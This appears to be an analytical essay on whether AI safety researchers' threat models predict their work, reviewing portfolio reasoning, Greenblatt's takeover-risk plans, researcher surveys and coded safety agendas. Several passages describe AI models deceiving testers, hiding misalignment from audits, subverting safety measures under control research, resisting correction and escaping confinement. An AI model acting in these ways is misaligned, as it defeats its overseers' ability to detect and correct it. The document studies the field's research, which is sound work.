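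An individual has less reason than a company to divide work among projects. At a credence of 40%, a researcher who splits her year between X and Y produces 4.3, less than the 4.6 she would get from X alone. Investors diversify because they don't want to lose everything, but someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe gains nothing from knowing that at least some of her work was relevant. At a company with hundreds of researchers, the fiftieth person on a project usually adds less than the first, and the company should move people to another project once that happens.

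Some of the work in the portfolio is meant to find out which danger is the main one. In the invented example, if a researcher with a credence of 40% could learn this for certain, she would choose X or Y accordingly. Her expected value would rise from 4.6 to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, so finding out would be worthwhile even if it took a quarter of her time, and other researchers could use the answer too.

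It may be very hard to find out which threat model is right. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. If a model passes even very hard tests, either alignment is going well or the model is deceiving its testers, and Anthropic thought it would be nearly impossible to tell which without interpretability. This gave it a reason to fund interpretability, even though it called the work a big, risky bet.

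A portfolio can also spread researchers too thinly to make much difference in any case. Suppose a company has ninety safety researchers, and each of the three cases needs sixty people to make any real difference. Putting thirty on each would achieve almost nothing, while putting sixty on one would give the company a chance if that case were real. Diversification works when the first few people on a problem achieve the most, but not when progress requires a large effort.

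Some activities are useful under one threat model and harmful under another. Anthropic builds frontier models partly because it thinks many safety problems can be studied only on large models. If alignment is achievable, access to those models could determine whether researchers achieve it. In the pessimistic case, building them hastens the arrival of systems that nobody should build. The company has acknowledged this trade-off, but a portfolio doesn't remove it, because the company must still decide whether to build each model.

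By 2026 Anthropic was organising its public goals differently. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in May, it sorts most of them into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and ties its expected precautions to how capable its models become. Anthropic does not say that the roadmap replaces the three cases. The new goals are easier to check because they have dates. For example, Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. It also reported postponing part of its more experimental security research from May to September to free resources for broad improvements. None of the listed goals is to work out whether the pessimistic case is real, although the planned assessments of its models could supply some evidence.

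A 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog includes a step for recognising failure. Developers audit a model with many methods while they train it. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment seems intractable. The procedure depends on the audits detecting misalignment. If a model hides its misalignment from every audit, the developers will see no failures and have no reason to change plans.

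### Planning for how hard the world will try

In "Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk" (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sorted scenarios by their political circumstances. Plan A requires a strong international agreement, with real enforcement and a slowdown. Plan D is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each AI company trying to put safety measures in place. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, and later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

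*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a later roadmap by Greenblatt and a co-author that focuses on Plan C. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months. They recommend that, by default, the company keep improving its AI until the systems could take over safety research, then use most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to do so. They expect something much less reasonable to happen in practice.

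The best project changes with the plan. Under Plan D, a safety team can't stop its company from training more capable models, so it may have to finish basic safety research on systems it would have preferred not to build yet. Plan B involves more help from the US government and could include sabotaging rival projects, so it might require AI with specific abilities. Greenblatt and his co-author discuss emulating human brains on computers, which might let people keep up with AI without trusting its judgement. One of them guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of massive effort with powerful AI, which makes it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. A researcher who wants to work on it should therefore consider the likelihood of a long slowdown before the quality of the science.

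The plans can also be used to estimate the value of political work, but the estimates are uncertain. Suppose a campaign makes Plan A one percentage point more likely, at the expense of Plan D. This lowers the risk of takeover by 0.38 percentage points on Greenblatt's original figures and by 0.26 on the revised ones. If a technical project would lower the risk by 0.3 points, the revision alone reverses the choice. Both estimates also assume that a campaign can bring about the whole difference in risk between the two plans. Governments might agree to Plan A only after a frightening incident that would have made companies more careful anyway, in which case the agreement would account for only part of the reduction in risk.

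*The current bottleneck is political will* objects that the framework treats political will as fixed, when people could try to change it. A researcher who asks only what would help under Plan D may never consider trying to leave Plan D. The essay acknowledges that its author has a stake in this, since advocacy is the think tank's business. The objection applies to a researcher who uses the plans as forecasts, but less to the later roadmap, which prioritizes buying time and making Plans A and B more likely. The roadmap suggests using AI to develop ways of verifying international agreements and to demonstrate risks to governments.

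*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Someone who reads it and takes up work on verifying treaties still has to multiply the value of that work under Plan A by the chance that Plan A happens. That chance includes anything the work itself adds, but the scenario's detail is no reason to estimate it higher.

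### Specialising and leaving the balance to the field

A researcher can also pick one threat model, work as though it were true, and rely on others to cover the rest. This gives her time to become an expert and lets her pursue ideas that are useful only if that threat model is right. It can also produce a better portfolio of work for the field than if every researcher divided their time among several threat models.

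*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* gives a reason for such a spread. It lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is false. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be only about 43%. The essay recommends adding projects that work when the assumptions behind other projects are false. If three projects each had an independent 50% chance of being sufficient alone, the chance that at least one was sufficient would be 87.5%.

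That figure is too optimistic if the projects share a weakness. For example, a company racing its competitors might not adopt better graders, interpretability tools or monitoring. A specialist can add breadth by choosing work that would still help if her colleagues' projects all failed for the same reason. Work on a treaty or on better defences outside the AI companies might qualify.

Specialisation also fails if everyone makes the same choice. If a hundred researchers all put misalignment at 30%, X is worth 3.7 to each of them and Y, the robust agenda, is worth 4. All hundred therefore choose Y, even though X would be worth far more in a case they all consider fairly likely. Once crowding lowers Y's value to a newcomer by more than 7.5%, the next person should choose X. Similarly, everyone could choose interpretability, Nanda's example of robustly good work, and leave nobody to work out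 whom a powerful AI should obey.

Researchers can correct for this only if they know what others are doing and don't all react at once. If all hundred read that X is neglected and switch to it at the same time, nobody is left working on Y. Funders and employers can do better by filling positions one at a time, provided they don't all agree on which agenda is robust.

Even an accurate count of how many people do each kind of work wouldn't show how many should. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites an estimate of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in US AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, and proposes moving to 1 to 1 or even to three advocates for every researcher. Judging this proposal requires estimating how much one more advocate would achieve compared with one more researcher, and the essay concedes that the effects of advocacy are mostly illegible.

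## Checking the link with surveys of researchers

To test whether threat models shape research, someone has to find out both what individual researchers fear and what they work on, because a count of how many people do each kind of work doesn't show why they do it. AI researchers have been surveyed many times, but usually about only their fears or only their work.

Comparing one survey of researchers' fears with another of their research priorities cannot show whether the two are linked, because the totals don't show how many people are in both groups. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 60 think misalignment is the main danger and 60 work on interpretability. The number who do both could be anything from 20 to 60. If it is 60, belief predicts work perfectly. If it is 36, belief predicts nothing, because 60% of those who fear misalignment work on interpretability and so do 60% of the others.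 If it is 20, those who fear misalignment are less likely than the others to work on interpretability.

The people surveyed must also differ in both their threat models and their work. If they all fear misalignment, that fear can't explain why some study neural networks and others draft treaties, and if they all do the same work, there is no difference to explain. Even a survey that met these conditions would directly test only the predictive claim that knowing a researcher's threat model lets someone guess her projects better than chance.

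### How far safety researchers disagree

The most detailed evidence that beliefs vary comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents estimated the likelihood of each of five scenarios, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after Nick Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. Two other scenarios came from Christiano and involved influence-seeking AI and easily measured goals. The last two were war and misuse.

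The median answer was 10% to 12.5% for every scenario except "other scenarios", where it was 20%. Individual respondents disagreed much more than these similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. That average would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. Beliefs therefore vary enough to explain some differences in work.

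Respondents had little confidence in their numbers, however. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for certainty like that about a fair die. This is a problem for any test of the link, because random error in the answers weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the belief measure × reliability of the work measure)

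Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If the true correlation between beliefs and work is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.5 for answers about beliefs and 0.8 for answers about work, a survey will find a correlation of only about 0.32. A survey could therefore find a weak correlation even when the link is fairly strong.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Clarke and colleagues point out that this may be because other catastrophes now seemed likelier to happen first. They chose to ask only about threat models, not interventions, so the survey doesn't show whether these respondents had also changed what they worked on.

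One reader, Maxime Riche, tried to fill this gap by matching each scenario with a field of work that would make it less likely. He estimated that work on cooperation was about half as valuable as work on the hard version of alignment. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this estimate, partly because the scenarios overlap and don't correspond to separate fields. Some improvements in cooperation, for example, would make both misalignment and war less likely. For the same reason, people who survey researchers can't assume that everyone who works on cooperation is worried about war.

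Clarke also reported only weak correlations between the scenarios, so respondents did not divide neatly into a few groups. Respondents were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may have weakened the correlations.

For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, but individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. Respondents could also tick separate boxes if they had done a lot of technical safety research or a lot of research on governance or strategy.

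Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disastrous failure in technical research above 10%. Among respondents from those organisations, 10 of the 15 technical researchers put it above 10%, compared with 1 of the 4 strategy researchers. We would expect this gap if beliefs shape work or if work shapes beliefs. But in a group this small, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 18% of the time even if work and beliefs were unrelated.

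The first question is also partly about whether technical research matters, and technical researchers have a professional reason to think it does. The comments are more informative than the averages. One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 50% to the second, explaining that work on deployment is very important and that "technical research" seemed to exclude it. The belief that deployment work is very important has clear consequences for what to work on, and a single question about the chance of catastrophe would not have revealed it.

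### Larger surveys outside the field

Much larger surveys mostly reach people who don't work on AI safety. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories.

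Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues present this low share as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on speculative dangers. Misuse was also the most common choice in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey of national-security specialists.

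That figure depends partly on how they divided the answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) are separate categories. With existential risk, these come to at most 12%, and probably less because one answer could be in up to three categories. Someone's greatest worry may also be the harm they expect soonest rather than the worst one they think possible.

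O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries between sectors and found only small differences. For instance, 7% of researchers in companies worried most about hype, compared with 4% elsewhere. The relative difference was larger between researchers who thought AGI was inevitable and those who did not: 5% of the first group worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the second.

Knowing someone's sector is a poor substitute for knowing what they work on, since one university may employ both a specialist in medical scans and an alignment theorist. There is also little reason to expect most of these people's fears to determine their research. Someone can consistently worry about fake news and work on medical scans, because she may not have chosen her work to prevent a disaster.

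For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 risks in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers from large companies, staff of government AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe, so the threshold is far below human extinction.

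Among the five most severe risks, AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%. This category includes harm from malicious users, misaligned systems and accidents, so the result doesn't show which threat model the experts found most plausible. The category also overlaps with the one for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in both.

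The study used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. This helps remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions. But it may also make answers more alike, and testing the link requires knowing how people differed when they chose their work. The experts rated which organisations are responsible for dealing with each risk, which is a different question from what they do about it themselves.

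### Researchers rating research

In another kind of survey, researchers judge which work is most valuable. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on making AI reliable and secure into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Only 53 took part. For importance, they scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they scored whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area's "promise".

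Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first for promise, with a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers ranked second, with about 20.2. Only three people rated the importance of each area. For the tests, their scores must have been 5, 5 and 4. If one of the fives had been a three, the tests' promise score would have fallen to about 17.3, and they would have ranked fourteenth. The result for detecting hidden capabilities, which ranked sixth, is less fragile because sixteen people rated it.

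O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only areas in which they had expertise. This made the answers better informed, but without ratings of each area from people outside it, they can't tell whether respondents favour their own work. They also couldn't check for this bias afterwards, because the replies were anonymous. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, but we should expect it from people rating their own specialities.

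O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately left governance out of the survey, so someone who thinks it is the best way to reduce the risk could not rate it. The ratings don't show which harm a person had in mind, since someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears scheming could both give evaluations a high score.

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, whom it recruited through posts on two online forums. The respondents considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising research, and theory the least. More than 60% also supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Researchers who want a pause can still do technical work without ignoring their own beliefs, because they may think they are much better at interpretability than at politics.

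### Fears and remedies from the same people

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and which research or other activity would reduce the risk most. Because the same person answered both questions, we can check whether the work each expert favored addresses the catastrophe they thought most likely.

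| Person | Main worry in the interview | Work they favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger | Models that deceive their developers | Interpretability, as the only reliable way to rule deception out |
| Nora Belrose | Extreme inequality that becomes permanent | Open-source AI, so that elites don't control the technology |
| Gillian Hadfield | AI that can't follow social rules, which destroys trust in institutions | Building AI that can learn those rules |
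| David Krueger | Failure to coordinate globally | Research that shows policymakers why AI needs governing |

The remedies fit the worries well. Belrose's view of a second threat also supports her choice. She put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of locked-in inequality at about 5%. She accepted that open-source AI makes misuse easier, but did not think the risk of terrorism was large enough to outweigh the benefits. Someone who shared her fear of inequality but expected engineered pandemics could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

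People with similar fears also recommended different work. Ajeya Cotra's story about Alex describes a deceptive model, the danger that concerns Hubinger most. But she wanted a larger share of effort to go to black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. She thought these could provide up to 85% of what was needed, and doubted there was enough time for the breakthroughs that interpretability required. She disagrees with Hubinger about tractability and timelines, so a questionnaire covering only the catastrophe would probably put them in the same group.

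Richard Ngo largely rejected the approach. When McLean asked for the theory of change behind building good scientific institutions, Ngo said he could make up answers but mostly tried not to, because it was "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps". If a survey required him to name the most likely catastrophe, his answer would have little to do with why he favours this work. Four interviewees, possibly including some already mentioned, leaned strongly towards uncertainty about how things would go wrong, and McLean often had to push people to describe anything concrete.

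These interviews suggest that researchers can connect their fears to remedies, but they are weaker evidence that the fears came first. McLean asked about both in the same conversation, which encourages people to make their answers consistent. Most of the answers are also about what the field should do rather than what the researchers themselves were doing. Hadfield is an exception, because she was already running experiments on whether AI agents could learn social rules.

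McLean chose people partly to get a range of opinions and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone he approached at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk. He warns that if seven people mentioned a view, the other ten did not necessarily disagree, because the conversations covered different topics.

### Comparing beliefs between occupations

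In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) compared beliefs and jobs more directly. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with nine statements he had drawn from interviews by Vael Gates.

The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that developers can always turn off a system that behaves badly. People in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and were more likely to work as safety researchers. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On whether developers can always turn AI off, they averaged 1.29,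 2.93 and 2.71 respectively.

These gaps are large, but they depend on very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people out of 111. Only seven of them seem to have rated the statements, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example, and 1.29 is 9/7). Most of the safety researchers also came from one Cambridge fellowship, which funded the study, so the gaps might reflect whom that fellowship admits or what it teaches.

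The comparison suggests that people who think AI could escape human control are more likely to work on safety. But it can't explain why one safety researcher studies the inside of a network and another drafts rules for companies, because Severin Field put all safety researchers in one group.

He did include an experiment. Each participant read one of four short, randomly assigned texts, then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Random assignment can show what a belief causes, provided that the text changes the belief. Here people became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. He also measured opinions rather than choices of work, so even a larger change would not have shown whether anyone would switch projects.

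### What safety leaders want more of

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers differences within the AI safety field. It reports February 2026 responses from 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, and agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and half of them saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2033.

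The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or less of their resources to various dangers. 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer was −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2, slightly in favour of fewer resources. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

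This is some of the best survey evidence that beliefs and priorities go together among people who work on AI risk. But respondents were saying how others should use additional resources, not what they had chosen to work on themselves. Someone who leads a team on misalignment might want the next researcher to work on coups because teams like hers already exist. One respondent said they had answered mainly according to which issues seemed most neglected.

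Another question has the same limitation. The leaders could pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. The other 85% may still consider technical research important, or even do it themselves. The results differ from those of the survey by O'Brien and colleagues partly because the leaders could choose governance over everything technical, an option that survey didn't offer.

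Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", objected in the comments that the process was an echo chamber. He wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Some widely read memos on the organisers' reading list argued for giving human takeover more priority. The organisers then surveyed the attendees and presented the results as what leaders in the field agree on.

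The organiser who replied accepted that the group was selected for views like these and that some people had read the memos before they answered. But readers' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and memos about the risks from aligned AI received many votes. The organiser also thought that many attendees had answered before they engaged with the memos, but did not have full data on this. Comparing early answers with late ones could help settle this, if the organisers recorded when people read the memos.

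Kulveit's objection to the wording is harder to answer. He suspected that some people thought they could expand everything, while others assumed a fixed total and so had to cut something. If so, two people who agree completely about misalignment could give opposite answers. The organiser's reply did not address this.

Another commenter listed groups that the summit might have underrepresented, including MIRI, the movement to pause AI and academic machine learning. Underrepresenting them would seriously weaken a test of the link, because people in these groups probably differ from the typical attendee in both their beliefs and their work.

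### How much 59 answers can show

The organisers also found a correlation of −0.25 between the year in which respondents expected AGI and their estimates of existential risk. People who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher. To see how uncertain this is, we can convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, find the 95% interval there and convert back. With n = 59:

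z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(0.75/1.25) = −0.255

standard error = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√56 = 0.134

95% interval for z = −0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.134, or −0.517 to 0.007

95% interval for r = −0.48 to 0.01

The data are therefore about as consistent with a fairly substantial correlation as with almost none. If the correlation is −0.25, timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² = 0.0625). The calculation also assumes that the attendees were a random sample, which they were not. Timelines and risk estimates are both beliefs, so even a precise correlation between them would not show what work anyone does.

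### A questionnaire that would test the link

Each survey lacks at least one of the things that the test needs.

| Survey | Replies | What it records about threat models | Closest it comes to recording work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 of 135 | Probabilities of five scenarios | Nothing reported |
| Bensinger | 44 of about 117 | Two probabilities | Technical research, strategy or both |
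| McLean | 17 interviews | Likeliest catastrophe | Research the person favours |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 analysed | Greatest worry | Sector |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | Ratings of 24 overlapping risks | Who is responsible for each risk |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 | Nothing specific | Areas of expertise |
| Severin Field | 111 of about 1,090 | Nine statements about AI | Safety, academia or industry |
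| Safety leaders' survey | 59 | Overall risk and timelines | Priorities for the field |

A better survey would start from a list of people who do different kinds of safety work, rather than from the guest list of a meeting. The list would include theorists, interpretability teams, evaluators, biosecurity specialists, governance researchers and campaigners for a pause. The survey would need about 125 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. That would take about 225 invitations at Clarke and colleagues' response rate, but more than 1,200 at O'Brien and colleagues' rate, and it might be hard to find that many suitable people.

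The questions about work should cover what respondents did, not what they recommend. Respondents could estimate how they divided their working hours over the past six months among, say, fifteen kinds of project. With their consent, someone outside their organisation could compare the answers with their papers or grants and then remove their names, since an employee may hesitate to say that a project her company favours would not prevent the catastrophe she expects.

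For threat models, respondents would give the probability of each catastrophe, using definitions that overlap as little as possible. Those who fear misalignment would also say how they expect it to arise, since flawed rewards and scheming call for different work. All respondents should be able to answer "other" or "no particular scenario", so that people like Ngo don't have to invent one. Half would answer the questions about work first and half the questions about threats, to show whether people adjust one set of answers to fit the other. Asking some respondents again a month later would show how much of the variation is random error.

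Everyone would then rate every kind of work on the list, including work they don't do, by estimating how much it would help against each threat, how crowded it is and how good they would be at it. An analyst could use these answers to calculate which project each person's beliefs favour, and check whether they work on it. A simple correlation can miss this kind of consistency, as the example of agendas X and Y showed.

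This still wouldn't show whether the beliefs came before the work. Respondents could say when they adopted their main threat model and when they started their current kind of project, although people remember such dates imperfectly. The survey could also ask what they would do if they became convinced of a different threat, chosen at random. People may say they would change careers and then not do it, so the survey should ask the same people about their beliefs and work again a year later.

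To test the predictive claim, judges could read each person's answers about threats and guess what kind of work that person does. Suppose that 75 of 125 respondents do technical research. A judge who always guessed "technical" would be right 60% of the time, so the threat models are useful only if they help judges beat that rate. If judges got 88 right, or about 70%, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since someone with a 60% chance on each guess would do that well only about 1% of the time. A second group of judges would see each person's degree, previous jobs and employer, and a third group would see all of this and the threat model too. If the third group did no better than the second, the threat models would add no predictive value beyond the background information.

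## Checking the link with agenda documents

A survey like this would take more than a year, but agenda documents already exist. In them, researchers and companies say which dangers worry them and how they expect their work to help, and anyone can compare this with what they later publish. The comparison mainly tests the logical claim, which is that the work would help if the threat model is correct.

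### How to code an agenda

Coding a document means summarizing it in a few entries that readers can compare across documents. For an agenda, the coder records the threat, the assumptions about how AI will develop, the step in the threat that the work is meant to prevent, and whether the resulting papers or tools address that step.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) is unusually easy to code, because an appendix explains how the work might reduce existential risk.

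| Entry | What the coder records |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | An AI system deceives people about things they can't check |
| Assumption | False answers are harder to keep consistent than honest ones |
| Step to break | The deception goes unnoticed |
| Output | Tests that look for contradictions between a model's answers |
| Does the output address the step? | In part |

In one test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether a defendant should get bail, then varied the charge or the criminal record. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), the answers moved the wrong way. For example, the model might refuse bail to one defendant but not to another with a worse record. The test exposes errors even when nobody knows the right decision. But these were ordinary mistakes by a model with no reason to deceive anyone, so the coder can record at most "in part". The researchers also warn that a consistent model can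 still be unsafe.

Coders should quote the passage behind each entry so that readers can dispute it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this for xAI, whose framework covers malicious use and loss of control. It also quotes the framework's mention of tracking how much of its code xAI's models write, which the evaluators judged too weak to show that the company manages the risk of automated AI research.

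The list of possible threats also affects the coding. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) maps the risks that OpenAI prioritises onto 24 categories, which other researchers had derived from more than 1,600 risks in published work. A coder with a shorter list may have to put a threat in a category that doesn't fit.

Two people should code each document separately. Suppose each of them marks half of 60 agendas as addressing deception, and they agree on 45. That is 75% agreement, but they would agree on about 50% by chance. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, gives:

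kappa = (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5

They have achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is too little to support fine distinctions.

Even perfect agreement between coders can't show that a team had a threat in mind before it chose the work. A team that enjoys studying the internals of neural networks might choose a project, then later write in a grant application that the project will help catch deceptive AI. Coders would record a perfect match, even if the team would have done the same work regardless of the threat. Earlier drafts, talks and proposals can sometimes show which came first.

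Coders can also compare one group's stated threats with another group's outputs. If those outputs match the threats as well as the first group's own outputs do, the original match is little evidence of why either group chose its work.

### What the 2025 Shallow Review counted

The largest body of coded agendas is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers about 70 agendas and links to some 800 papers, posts and other pages. A full entry gives the agenda's theory of change and its target case, which is how hard a version of the alignment problem the work is designed for (average, pessimistic or worst). It also gives the general approach, staff numbers, funders, critiques, recent outputs and the problems the agenda addresses.

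The problems come from a list of thirteen that a researcher known as davidad published in August 2023. According to the Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the reviewers added their "best guess" about which of these problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. They are not specialists in most of the work, and spent about two hours on each entry. They asked ten friends to read the draft and then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check, but they don't mention anyone independently repeating their classifications. The counts in the Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* therefore reflect what outsiders thought the work would help with, which may not be what the researchers feared.

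| Problem | Agendas linked to it |
| --- | --- |
| Goals generalise badly to new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Almost any goal is a reason to seek power and survival | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| An AI with a goal has reason to resist correction | 6 |
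| The transition to powerful AI should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| People can't bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI | 1 |
| The necessary plans may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

Each of the 128 entries links one agenda to one problem, since an agenda can address several problems. The three most frequently linked problems account for 79 entries, or 62%. If the entries were spread evenly, any three problems would account for 23%. These three problems are close to the accounts of misalignment that start from bad generalisation, deception and flawed rewards.

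The links are a poor guide to how many people work on each problem. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, the routine training of models to behave better, yet it links none of that work to any problem. The Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a mathematical programme with about three staff, counts as much as any other agenda. Control is also missing from the counts because its entry has no linked problem, although few agendas have a clearer threat model. Its researchers assume that AI systems are misaligned and trying to subvert safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work from them anyway.

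The zero for the last problem in the table is also open to question. Debate between AI systems could help people check plans they could not judge alone, so another coder might well have linked it to that problem. That one decision would reverse the finding that nobody works on the problem.

### How much the exclusions explain

Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to prevent AI systems from having large unintended effects. This definition excludes misuse, policy, strategy, standards, legislation and most work on restraining AI capabilities. People who fear that someone else will deploy unsafe AI first would mostly choose these excluded kinds of work, so a low count for that problem was almost inevitable.

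If the reviewers had included 30 policy agendas and linked each one only to races, the count for races would have risen from 3 to 33, the highest on the list. The current top three problems would then have accounted for 79 of 158 links, or 50%. The low rank of races is therefore not evidence that safety researchers neglect them.

Leaving out misuse had a subtler effect, because the review still included some work against it. The theory of change for unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) mentions virology and hacking. The one for data filtering mentions information with both harmful and harmless uses, and the one for safeguards mentions monitoring for misuse. But misuse is not one of the thirteen problems. The reviewers linked data filtering to bad generalisation and fragile values, safeguards to fooled supervisors and escape, and unlearning to escape, hacked supervisors and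 humanlike minds. Someone who used only the problem field would conclude that all three agendas were about misalignment.

This relabelling hardly affects the concentration. Without those seven links, the top three would have 76 of 121, or 63%. Since the exclusions mostly removed work on other dangers, they also can't explain why three technical problems attract so many more agendas than the other technical problems. One explanation is that researchers think those three matter most. But the three are also broad, and the reviewers say their review mostly captured work on problems that people can already write papers about.

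### Optimism inferred from the work

The target case seems a better test of the link because it appears to record a belief. It varies sharply with the type of research in the Shallow Review's table of agendas.

| Type of research | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case | None given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box (studying or changing behaviour) | 16 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| White-box (studying a model's internal workings) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
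| Theory | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

None of the nine theory agendas targets the average case, while 16 of the 25 black-box agendas do. This fits the idea that pessimists do theory and optimists train models. But the reviewers also assigned each agenda's target case, which they describe as the optimism the agenda implies. If they inferred that theorists are pessimists partly from the choice to do theory, the table would show this pattern whatever the theorists believe.

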